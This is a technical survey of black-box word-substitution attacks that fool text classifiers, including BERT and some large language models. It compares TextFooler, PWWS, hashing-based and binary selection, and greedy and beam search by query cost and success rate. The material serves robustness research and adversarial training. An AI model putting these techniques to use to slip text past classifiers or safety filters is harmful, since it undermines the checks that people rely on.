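# Search-based and sampling-based methods for generating adversarial text, and what they cost to run

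## What a black-box text attack does and how the two families differ

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of several classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An adversarial attack changes a few words in a text that the classifier labels correctly, so that the classifier gives it a different label but a human reader would not. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

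The classifier under attack is called the victim model. The altered text is called an adversarial example, provided that its true label has stayed the same. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to fool a model that identifies gender. The model's prediction changes, but so does the true label, so the attack is invalid. No program can check the true label of a new text with certainty, because such a program would be a perfect classifier. Attacks therefore rely on rules about how far the text may drift from the original.

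Researchers use these attacks to test how easily a classifier is fooled and to generate training data, since training on adversarial examples may make a classifier harder to fool. Such training requires many adversarial texts, so the resources needed to generate each one start to matter.

### What the attacker can see

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only send it texts and read its outputs. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) makes these assumptions. A query is one text sent to the victim model, together with the output it returns. White-box attacks use the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect its output, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

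Black-box attacks differ in the model output they need. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes score-based attacks, which need the probability of each class; decision-based attacks, which need only the predicted class; and blind attacks, which use no output. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) adds transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker trains a stand-in model and attacks it, hoping the results also fool the real one. The distinction between score-based and label-only access (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label") matters most here.

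Suppose a swap lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.80. With scores, the attacker learns that the swap helped and can build on it. With labels only, the answer is "positive" before and after, and a swap that nearly worked looks just like a useless one. Most of the methods in the literature need scores. Maheshwary and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, and recent work on label-only attacks starts from the same complaint. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, whose victims include a large language model, Qwen2.5, put the limit on queries into the definition of the problem itself. Their attacker has to find a text that meets four conditions at once:

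- the victim model's label for it differs from the true label;
- the share of changed words is at most a threshold ρ;
- its similarity to the original is at least a threshold τ;
- the attacker has used no more than B queries, the query budget.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a paper and software library, builds every attack from four interchangeable parts. Most later comparisons use this scheme.

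The goal function defines when the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, so the two are equivalent when there are only two classes. The transformation is the set of permitted changes, such as replacing a word with a neighbour from a thesaurus. The constraints exclude altered texts that differ too much from the original. The remaining texts form the search space, and the search algorithm determines which of them to send to the victim model, and in what order. With score-based access, it usually tries to increase one minus the probability of the true label.

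Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks in this way and found that many share parts. TextFooler, which ranks the words of a text and replaces them in order, draws its substitutes from the same kind of source as the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. The two attacks use different search algorithms and different constraints, so if one succeeds more often, the search algorithm may or may not be the reason.

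*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints on adversarial text into four kinds and illustrates each with a change to "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. A string of misspellings breaks the constraint on overlap, which limits how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks the fourth constraint, because it would make a reader suspicious.

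Software can only approximate these constraints. It can require a minimum cosine similarity between a sentence encoder's vectors for the two texts, the same part of speech for the old and new words, or no errors from a grammar checker. These checks miss some changes in meaning. When the researchers asked people whether the changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. They then kept TextFooler's search process, tightened its similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the method finds a text that changes the prediction, fell from over 80% to under 20%. Because the rate depends so heavily on the constraints, it is weak evidence on its own of how good a search algorithm is.

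### Where substitutes come from

A substitute is a word that the attack may use to replace a word in the input. Nearly all substitutes come from four sources.

Counter-fitted word embeddings are the most common source of replacement words. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts, including opposites, get similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with either word in a restaurant review might well reverse the review's meaning.

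Counter-fitting repairs the vectors afterwards. It measures the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and then adjusts all the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears only when the two vectors stand at right angles or further apart;
- for each pair of known synonyms, d itself, which pulls them together;
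- for each pair of words that were close neighbours to begin with, any increase in d, which stops the repair from wrecking what the vectors had already captured.

The antonym and synonym pairs came from two existing dictionaries of word relations. After the repair, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The last is a verb, which is a good reason to add a part-of-speech constraint. Alzantot and colleagues took up to eight neighbours of a word within a fixed distance, then used a language model to keep the four that best fitted the surrounding text.

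WordNet, a large hand-built lexical database of English, lists synonyms for words. These are fairly safe substitutes, but there are few of them, and many words, especially proper nouns, have none. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses WordNet's synonyms and adds a way to replace names. Its attack can swap the name of a person or place for another of the same type, choosing the most frequent one that never occurs in texts of the true class.

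HowNet describes words by their sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. Its editors labelled each sense of over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words, using about 2,000 sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second and the part of speech matches. Their example is the word "pie" in a sentence from a film review. WordNet had no synonym for it. The embedding method gave six words, among them "tart" and "shoemaker" (presumably by way of "cobbler"). HowNet gave "cheese", "ham", "chocolate" and 60 others. Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, and they are if the replacement only has to preserve the review's sentiment, but a stricter constraint on meaning would reject "ham".

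The fourth source is a masked language model, a neural network trained to fill in missing words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the top K predictions of one such model, BERT, as substitutes at each position. It leaves the original word visible, which keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Because the substitutes depend on the whole sentence, they tend to read smoothly. But they can include antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gap, so Li and colleagues used a dictionary to filter out antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers.

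The number of substitutes varies widely by source. On SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.27 substitutes per word from embeddings with a language-model filter, 3.08 from WordNet and 10.97 from HowNet. They found a similar gap for longer reviews and for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A masked language model has no fixed number of substitutes, because the attacker chooses the number, K.

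### How many texts there are to try

Take a text of W words in which every word has T substitutes. At each position the attacker can keep the word or use one of the T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options. The choices at different positions combine freely, so the options multiply, to (T + 1)^W texts. One of these is the original, in which every word stays, and taking it away leaves

(T + 1)^W − 1

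altered texts, the formula that Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give. If the words have different numbers of substitutes, the product of all the (T + 1) terms takes the place of the power.

A 20-word review with three substitutes per word has 4^20 − 1 variants, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 35 years. With 11 substitutes per word, roughly the number HowNet supplies, the count rises to about 4 × 10^21. Longer texts raise it even more. The film reviews in IMDB, another standard collection, average 234 words, and with three substitutes per word, the number of variants for a review of that length has 141 digits.

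These are upper limits, since constraints remove many of the combinations. Zang and colleagues, for instance, discarded any text with more than 25% of its words changed. That allows at most five changes in the 20-word review, so the number of combinations falls to the sum of C(20, k) × 3^k for k from 1 to 5, or about 4.2 million. At the same thousand queries per second, trying them all would take 70 minutes for one short review, so an attacker who needs many adversarial texts still can't try everything. Every practical method searches a tiny part of the space, and the methods differ in how they choose that part.

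### Rule or random draw

Search-based attacks use a rule to choose the next candidate text, while sampling-based attacks choose it by a random draw.

A search-based method follows a fixed rule to choose which word to replace next. The attack may measure each word's saliency, meaning how much the probability of the true label falls when that word is missing, and replace words in descending order. It may try every substitute at every position and keep the best. It may also go from left to right, as one of Ren and colleagues' baselines does. If such an attack runs twice on the same text, with the same substitutes and the same victim model, it will send the same queries in the same order. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports that greedy selection of this sort remains among the most widely used approaches to black-box text attacks.

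A sampling-based method draws positions, substitutes or whole texts at random, and keeps or recombines the better results. Genetic algorithms, particle swarms and Markov chains belong here. Two runs will normally differ unless the programmer fixes the seed of the random number generator. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) makes the same distinction when it compares its own genetic algorithm with BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack ranks the words and works down the list, while the genetic algorithm picks words at random to avoid local optima, which are texts that no single further change improves, although better texts exist elsewhere.

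A method counts as sampling-based if it makes even one random draw, and few such methods are entirely random. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, for example, picks a word at random, then tries the available substitutes and uses a fixed rule to keep the best one.

The names "search-based" and "sampling-based" are not standard, and the sources classify attacks in several different ways. Yoo and colleagues call every method a search algorithm, including genetic algorithms, and mark in a table which ones are deterministic. This gives the same split as the one here, without the names. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, contrast "greedy" attacks with "combinatorial optimization". Zang and colleagues, however, treat all word-level attacks as combinatorial optimization and the greedy method as one way of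 doing it. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) contrast "hierarchical search" with "optimization". Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, compare "simple heuristics" with "optimization-based methods", by which they mean attacks that estimate gradients from queries.

One borderline case is a variant of the greedy method tested by Yoo and colleagues, which takes the words in random order and picks the best substitute for each by the usual rule. They list it among the ranking methods, as a check on whether ranking helps, but it counts as sampling-based because a random draw decides which word comes next. It needs few queries because it skips the ranking step and shuffles the words only once. The sampling methods that need many queries are those that keep drawing, over a whole population of texts or a long chain of them.

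Simulated annealing is also sampling-based. Like a greedy method, it alters one text at a time and has no population, but it sometimes accepts a worse text, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. Even a version that proposed its changes in a fixed order would be sampling-based, because a random draw would still decide whether the next change starts from the old text or the new one.

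## Ranking words by saliency and replacing them in order

Most search-based attacks work in two stages. The attack first scores every word of the input by how much the victim model seems to rely on it. It then replaces the words one by one, starting with the highest score, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), attacks rank words because starting with the most influential ones can reduce the number of words they need to change.

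### Scoring a word by taking it away

The usual score is the word's saliency. To measure it, the attacker either deletes the word or masks it with an "unknown" token, the placeholder that a model uses for words outside its vocabulary, and queries the victim model with the damaged text. If x is the text and y its true label, the saliency of word i is

S_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x without word i).

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a review, and 0.60 after "delightful" is removed. The saliency of "delightful" is 0.35. A word's saliency is negative if the word made another label more likely. Scoring a text takes one query per word, plus one for the original.

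Yoo and colleagues found that masking a word and deleting it lead to about equally successful attacks. Maheshwary and colleagues object that removing a word either way changes the meaning of the text, so the attacker can't tell whether the probability fell because the word mattered or because the model received a different and possibly broken sentence. For example, removing "not" from "not good" reverses the opinion being classified.

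### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the original label. If the deletion also changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. For example, if deleting a word in a two-class problem lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.30, the probability of "negative" rises by the same 0.60, and the word scores 1.20. Words whose deletion alone changes the label therefore go to the top of the ranking. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

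For each remaining word, in order, the attack does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 neighbours of the word from the counter-fitted embeddings, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each of the others into the text as it now stands, and discards any whose sentence-encoder similarity is below a threshold.
4. It queries the victim model with the texts that are left. If some of them change the label, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the substitute that leaves the true label with the lowest probability, as long as that is lower than before, and goes on to the next word.

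Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. These are their results against BERT, trained as a classifier:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
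| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older kinds of network were easier to fool. TextFooler used 524 queries per text to reduce accuracy on IMDB to zero for a convolutional network, which classifies a text from short windows of words. Morris and colleagues showed that all these results depend on TextFooler's loose constraints.

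### Weighting saliency by the damage a substitute can do

A high saliency means that the model depends on a word, but the attacker may only replace the word, not delete it. "Masterpiece" may be the most salient word in a review, but if its only synonym is just as flattering, replacing it achieves nothing. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), the method of Ren and colleagues, therefore tests the substitutes before deciding the order in which to replace words.

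For each word i, PWWS tries every permitted substitute in the original text and records the largest fall in the probability of the true label:

ΔP*_i = max over substitutes w′ of [P(y | x) − P(y | x with w′ in place of word i)].

It also measures the saliency S_i by masking. The two numbers combine into a score

H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP*_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_j e^(S_j).

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS sorts the words by H and replaces each in turn with its best substitute until the label changes.

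Take a text with just two replaceable words. Word 1 has a saliency of 0.40, but its best substitute lowers the probability by only 0.05. Word 2 has a saliency of 0.10 and a substitute that lowers the probability by 0.30. Ranking by saliency alone would attack word 1 first. For PWWS, the exponentials are e^0.40 ≈ 1.49 and e^0.10 ≈ 1.11, which give weights of about 0.57 and 0.43. The scores are then

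- word 1: 0.57 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03;
- word 2: 0.43 × 0.30 ≈ 0.13.

PWWS replaces word 2 first. In a longer text, the softmax divides its total among more words, so all the scores shrink, but these two words stay in the same order.

Saliency has less influence on the order than the method's name suggests. The ratio between the weights of two words is e raised to the difference between their saliencies, here e^0.30, or about 1.35. Word 1 would have gone first only if its substitute had lowered the probability by more than 0.22. Two saliencies in the same text can't differ by more than 1, because each is the same starting probability minus another probability, so the ratio never exceeds e, about 2.7. The ratio between the falls in probability that two substitutes cause has no such limit and can easily reach ten. In practice, PWWS therefore orders words mostly by ΔP*, and saliency affects the order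 mainly when two words have similar values of ΔP*.

The price is a query for every substitute of every word, before the attack has changed anything.

### The original PWWS experiments

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB, AG's News (four news topics) and Yahoo! Answers (questions in ten topics). They attacked convolutional networks that take words or characters as input, and LSTMs, which process text in sequence and retain information from earlier in it. Every attack drew its substitutes from WordNet, and the researchers generated 2,000 adversarial examples with each.

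PWWS had three black-box baselines. The random baseline swaps words for random synonyms until the label changes. The word-order baseline goes through the text from left to right and picks the most damaging synonym for each word. The plain-saliency baseline picks synonyms the same way but takes the words in descending order of S. The table gives the victim's accuracy after each attack, with the share of words replaced in brackets.

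| Dataset and victim | No attack | Random | Word order | Plain saliency | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 86.6% | 45.4% (22.0%) | 10.0% (15.1%) | 9.6% (14.4%) | 5.5% (3.8%) |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.9% | 37.8% (17.8%) | 3.6% (4.3%) | 3.9% (4.7%) | 2.0% (3.4%) |
| AG's News, character CNN | 89.7% | 67.8% (27.4%) | 58.5% (26.5%) | 62.5% (21.9%) | 56.3% (18.9%) |
| AG's News, word CNN | 90.6% | 74.1% (22.2%) | 60.7% (20.3%) | 59.7% (20.2%) | 56.7% (16.8%) |
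| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.0% | 74.5% (40.9%) | 62.5% (37.1%) | 62.5% (39.8%) | 53.0% (35.1%) |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 96.0% | 82.1% (31.7%) | 69.2% (30.1%) | 66.7% (30.4%) | 57.7% (25.4%) |

PWWS lowered accuracy the most and changed the fewest words in every row. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 9.5 percentage points more than plain saliency did. The difference in words changed was largest for the word-level CNN on IMDB, where PWWS replaced 3.8% of the words and plain saliency replaced 14.4%.

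Ranking words by saliency alone worked about as well as replacing them from left to right. Saliency lowered accuracy further against three victim models, less against two, and by the same amount against the last. It helped more to know which words had a damaging substitute.

The random baseline changed 20 words in one negative IMDB review before the word CNN classified it as positive. PWWS got the same result by changing one word, the reviewer's score, from "1/10" to "1/7". In another review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the prediction from positive, with 97% confidence, to negative.

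Ren and colleagues also tested whether people still chose the right label, using six workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On texts generated to attack the word-level CNN, human accuracy was 98% for the originals and 93% for the altered versions, while the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. The workers rated the altered texts as more likely to have been modified by a machine, giving them an average of 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 for the originals.

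### What an order is worth

Jin and colleagues concluded that ranking is crucial after running TextFooler against BERT with the words in random order. This version changed the same share of words as the normal attack. BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% with ranking to 68.3% with random order on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News, and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

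Maheshwary and colleagues ran a similar test and got a much milder result. They also attacked BERT, with WordNet synonyms, but let the random-order attack run for as long as it needed. On IMDB, it succeeded on 90.5% of the texts, against 96.4% with their own ranking, and changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. It used fewer queries, 508 against 563, because it didn't have to rank the words first. The same pattern appeared on Yelp and on MultiNLI, another sentence-pair task.

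The two results are consistent once the number of changed words is taken into account. A random order uses up most of a fixed allowance of changes on words that don't matter, but with no limit it eventually reaches the important ones. Ranking therefore mainly reduces the number of changes, which makes the text more likely to keep its meaning and pass a strict constraint. It has a smaller effect on success, and it can either increase or decrease the number of queries.

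Random choice works less well for substitutes than for positions. Berger and colleagues built a baseline that takes positions in random order and draws each substitute at random. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this baseline that keeps sampling. Against BERT on IMDB, it lowered accuracy only to 62.8%, though it used just 125 queries per text.

### What a fixed ranking misses

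All the saliencies and values of ΔP* describe the original text, so they are out of date after the first replacement.

A saliency ranking can underrate two words that make the same point, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and boring", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. The probability is 0.93 without "dull", 0.92 without "boring", and 0.40 without either. The two saliencies are only 0.02 and 0.03, so a ranking may put both words near the bottom, although together they decide the label. Once the attack replaces "dull" with a neutral word, the saliency of "boring" rises above 0.5, but an attack that ranked the words only once still uses the old value of 0.03.

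One replacement can also weaken the effect of another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, point out that replacing the three top-ranked words may fail where replacing only the first and third would have worked. The second substitute lowered the probability of the correct label when PWWS tested it alone, but it may raise that probability once the first word has been replaced. PWWS still makes the second replacement and never reverses it. Yang and colleagues argue that because PWWS ranks the words only once, its attacks can get stuck in local optima and replace more words than necessary.

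TextFooler is less exposed to this problem than PWWS. Both rank the words only once, but TextFooler chooses each substitute in the current text and accepts it only if the probability falls. PWWS fixes both the order and the substitutes in advance. Because the substitutes are fixed, any order would lead to the same final text, with every replaceable word changed. The order determines only which texts the attack tries before the final one, and if none of these texts or the final text fools the model, the attack fails.

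Yang and colleagues' method keeps the best combinations found so far and tests several candidates for the next word to replace. After word 1, for example, it tries replacing words 1 and 2 together, words 1 and 3 together, and so on. Greedy search goes further and rescores every position after each replacement, which takes many more queries. Most work on ranking has instead tried to reduce the number of queries.

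### Rankings learned on other data

These attacks are still criticized for needing too many queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which proposes an attack that transfers from other models, says that query-based methods need more queries than an attacker can realistically make. Ranking words more efficiently would reduce the number, but ranking accounts for only some of the queries. TextFooler uses about one query per word for ranking. On IMDB, that is roughly 215 of the 524 queries against the convolutional network (41%), but only 19% of the 1,134 against BERT. The remaining queries test substitutes.

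*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the victim model. It trains two networks, a selector and a classifier, on a dataset similar to the victim's, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB model. The selector picks a fixed number of words from each text, and the classifier predicts the label from those words alone. Training pushes the selector towards the words that carry the most information about the label. The attacker then runs only the selector on the text to be attacked, ranks the words by its internal scores, and replaces them using TextFooler's replacement stage.

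Against BERT on IMDB, the method cut the average number of queries by 11%, from 980.5 with TextFooler to 873.5. Reductions on long and medium-length reviews ranged from 6% to 12%. On the 20-word reviews of MR, they were under 4%, and against BERT the method needed slightly more queries than TextFooler. The attack was nearly as successful as TextFooler, leaving the victim's accuracy at most about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

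On 215-word texts, borrowing a ranking instead of computing one saved 107 queries against BERT, 60 against an LSTM and 40 against a convolutional network. This was less than the roughly 215 queries expected from skipping the ranking, because the borrowed ranking was worse and the attack had to work through more words. Against the convolutional network, it changed 9.1 words per text, compared with 5.8 for TextFooler, and each extra word meant another round of substitutes to test.

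### Attention and hashing

Maheshwary and colleagues score words as PWWS does, by combining a word's importance with the damage its substitutes can do, but they estimate both quantities with fewer queries to the target model.

The attack ranks words by importance using an attention model, a network that learns to give each word a weight when it classifies a text. This model is trained on a different dataset from the victim model's, and one pass through it scores every word without querying the victim.

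The attack estimates each word's damage score without testing every substitute. It builds all the altered texts for a word, turns each into a vector with a sentence encoder, and sorts the vectors into buckets by locality-sensitive hashing. The hashing draws five random directions and records which side of each direction a vector lies on. This gives at most 32 buckets, and similar texts tend to land in the same one. The attack then queries the model with one randomly chosen text per bucket, assuming that the others in the bucket would affect the model in nearly the same way. The largest fall in the model's confidence becomes the word's damage score. The attack ranks words by attention weight multiplied by damage score.

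Hashing sometimes puts similar texts in different buckets. Two vectors 18 degrees apart fall on the same side of a random direction with probability 0.9, and on the same side of all five with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. The attack therefore repeats the hashing 15 times with new directions and keeps the round that produced the fewest buckets. Because it draws these directions at random, it is a sampling-based method by the definition used here, although it otherwise works like PWWS.

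With the same substitutes and constraints as PWWS, the attack used 62% to 74% fewer queries. For BERT on IMDB, the average number of queries fell from 1,584 to 563. With TextFooler's substitutes and constraints, the reduction was smaller, between 12% and 39%. The success rate was never more than 2 points lower in either comparison. However, against BERT, the attack changed 7.5% of the words in IMDB reviews, while PWWS changed 5.2%, and the gap was similar on the other two datasets.

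### Testing fewer substitutes

BufferSearch, an attack by Lv and colleagues, ranks words exactly as TextFooler does but aims to reduce the work of choosing substitutes, which takes more computation than the ranking. It keeps a table from earlier attacks that records, for each word and true label, how far each substitute lowered the probability of that label.

When the same word comes up again, BufferSearch sorts its known substitutes by their average effect and takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. It then queries only the substitutes whose past effect was significantly greater than the benchmark's, using Welch's t-test with a lenient significance level of 0.3. For a word that isn't in the table yet, it tries all the synonyms.

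Over nine combinations of dataset and victim, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average, and the victim's accuracy after the attack was at most 1.3 points higher than with TextFooler. The savings were largest on short texts, at 40% to 47% on MR, and smallest on IMDB, at 22% to 28%. This pattern is the reverse of Explain2Attack's because ranking takes a larger share of the queries in a long text, and BufferSearch doesn't reduce the ranking queries. The two methods save queries at different stages, so an attacker could use both.

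The table is built from earlier attacks, so the method suits someone attacking many texts. The history doesn't have to be very large. When Lv and colleagues increased it from 1,000 texts to 10,000, the results improved only slightly.

### Halving the text

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, designed BinarySelect so that researchers without powerful hardware could run attacks. The method deletes the first half of the text and queries the model, then does the same with the second half. It then splits the half whose deletion lowered the probability more, and repeats the process until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so a text of n words takes about 2·log₂(n). A 256-word text needs 16 queries, compared with 256 for deleting each word in turn.

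The method stores every result in a tree. To find the next word, it returns to the unexplored stretch of text with the largest drop and continues searching. In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, it found its first word after 17 queries on average and its tenth after 57, whereas deleting the words one by one took 231 queries.

In 583 of the 1,000 reviews, the word that ordinary deletion ranked first was not among BinarySelect's first ten. One likely cause is that words with opposite effects cancel out. If "superb" is in the same half of the review as several complaints, deleting that half may barely change the probability. Deleting blocks also has an advantage, since removing "dull and boring" together would identify important words that single deletions miss.

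In full attacks with WordNet synonyms and at most 15 changed words, the outcome depended on the length of the text. These are the results against ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT:

| Dataset | Average words | Queries, word-by-word deletion | Queries, BinarySelect | Accuracy after, deletion | Accuracy after, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 318 | 172 | 51.8% | 66.9% |
| Yelp | 157 | 217 | 150 | 43.5% | 51.7% |
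| AG's News | 43 | 111 | 111 | 46.2% | 48.2% |

On IMDB the method reduced queries by nearly half, but about a third fewer attacks succeeded. On AG's News it didn't reduce queries at all. The limit of 15 words also makes a considerable difference. When Ghosh and Rusert removed it and attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB, BinarySelect used 526 queries and word-by-word deletion used 407, with almost the same success. An attack that has to change many words explores most of the tree, so it uses queries on the blocks as well as the single words.

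### Hybrid and dynamic selection

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* presents Hybrid Select, which is meant to keep the speed of splitting while avoiding its mistakes. It divides the text into N parts, picks the part whose deletion most lowers the classifier's confidence, and divides that part again. Once the part is no longer than 10% of the text, it deletes single words instead. In a 200-word text with N = 3, the parts shrink from 67 words to 22 to 7, which takes nine queries. Testing each of the seven remaining words brings the total to 16. BinarySelect needs about as many queries to find its first word, so any saving over it has to come later in the attack.

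A sentence-level version first splits the text at sentence boundaries. Dynamic Select sets N to whichever value needed the fewest queries for texts of similar length in a separate validation set.

This time the attacks could change any number of words. Average queries for successful attacks on DistilBERT were as follows, with N = 3 for both hybrids:

| Dataset | Word-by-word deletion | BinarySelect | Hybrid | Sentence-level hybrid |
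|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 425 | 484 | 392 | 362 |
| Yelp | 329 | 400 | 346 | 319 |
| AG's News | 153 | 153 | 138 | 164 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (20-word reviews) | 50 | 54 | 38 | 38 |

The success rates in each row are within one point of each other, so the method saves queries with almost no loss of success, but the savings are modest. The paper's headline figure of about 25% is the drop from 484 to 362 queries on IMDB, measured against BinarySelect. Word-by-word deletion uses fewer queries than BinarySelect there, and the saving against it is 15%. On Yelp the saving against deletion is 3%, and on AG's News the sentence-level version uses more queries than deletion, presumably because a news item of 43 words has few sentences to choose between.

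Results against larger language models were mixed. On IMDB, Hybrid Select cut the queries against GPT-2 from 593 to 475 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. Against Llama 3, it saved only three queries out of 430. On Yelp, it needed slightly more queries against GPT-2 than deletion did. Combining the hybrid and dynamic methods worked well against most victim models, but on IMDB it lowered the success rate from 90% to 69% against GPT-2 and from 98% to 73% against GPT-Neo, another early open model.

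The paper also compares its methods with PWWS, which used 1,498 queries per successful attack against DistilBERT on IMDB, about four times as many as the sentence-level hybrid. PWWS changed fewer words, 5% compared with 9% for the hybrid.

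## Greedy and beam search over all positions

Greedy search queries the victim model again before every change, unlike an attack with a fixed ranking. It tests every permitted substitute at every position, with one query for each resulting text, and keeps the text that gives the true label the lowest probability. It repeats this from the new text, at all the positions still open, until the predicted label changes or no permitted change is left.

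In a 20-word review with three substitutes per word, greedy search takes 60 queries for the first change, 57 for the second, and 270 for five changes. An attack that ranks the words first would need 20 queries for the ranking and 15 for the substitutes of the top five words. Greedy search uses the extra queries to rescore the substitutes for the remaining words after each change. TextAttack includes a 2017 greedy attack of this kind by Kuleshov and colleagues, which takes its substitutes from word embeddings and caps the number of words it may change.

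Beam search keeps the b best texts at each step, where b is the beam width, and tries every further change to each of them. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

Yoo and colleagues credit this use of beam search to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). HotFlip is a white-box attack that mostly swaps single characters, using the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. With a beam width of 10 and at most 10% of the characters changed, it made a news classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts. Greedy search succeeded less often, especially when the classifier had to be confident in the wrong label.

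Without gradients, the attacker needs a query for each of those estimates. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate that making r changes with a beam width of b takes about b × r passes through the model with gradients and b × r × L × |V| queries without them, where L is the length of the text in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For ten changes to a 200-character text, with a beam width of 10 and a 70-character alphabet, that is about 100 passes against 1.4 million queries. Word-level attacks need far fewer queries because each word has only a handful of substitutes.

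### A pair of changes that greedy search misses

Suppose an attack on a two-class model can make at most two of three possible changes, a, b and c, each to a different word.

| Changes made | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| a | 0.88 |
| b | 0.90 |
| c | 0.80 |
| a and c | 0.78 |
| b and c | 0.80 |
| a and b | 0.40 |

Greedy search picks change c first, because no other single change lowers the probability as much. In the second round it can only add to c, so the probability ends at 0.78 and the attack fails. A beam of width 2 keeps both c and a after the first round. In the second round it extends each one, reaches 0.40 by combining a and b, and succeeds.

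With only three changes to choose from, the beam tests every pair, so it will find any pair that works. Beam search saves tests on longer texts. The 20-word review has 1,710 possible pairs of changes, and a beam of width 2 tests at most 114 of them.

The beam search also needed some luck. If a fourth change, d, had lowered the probability to 0.85, the beam would have kept c and d and dropped a. A wider beam would have kept a, but if a had also had no effect on its own, the first round could not have distinguished it from dozens of useless changes. The limit of two changes matters a good deal because, with three allowed, greedy search would have taken c, then a, and then very probably b, succeeding with one more change than it needed.

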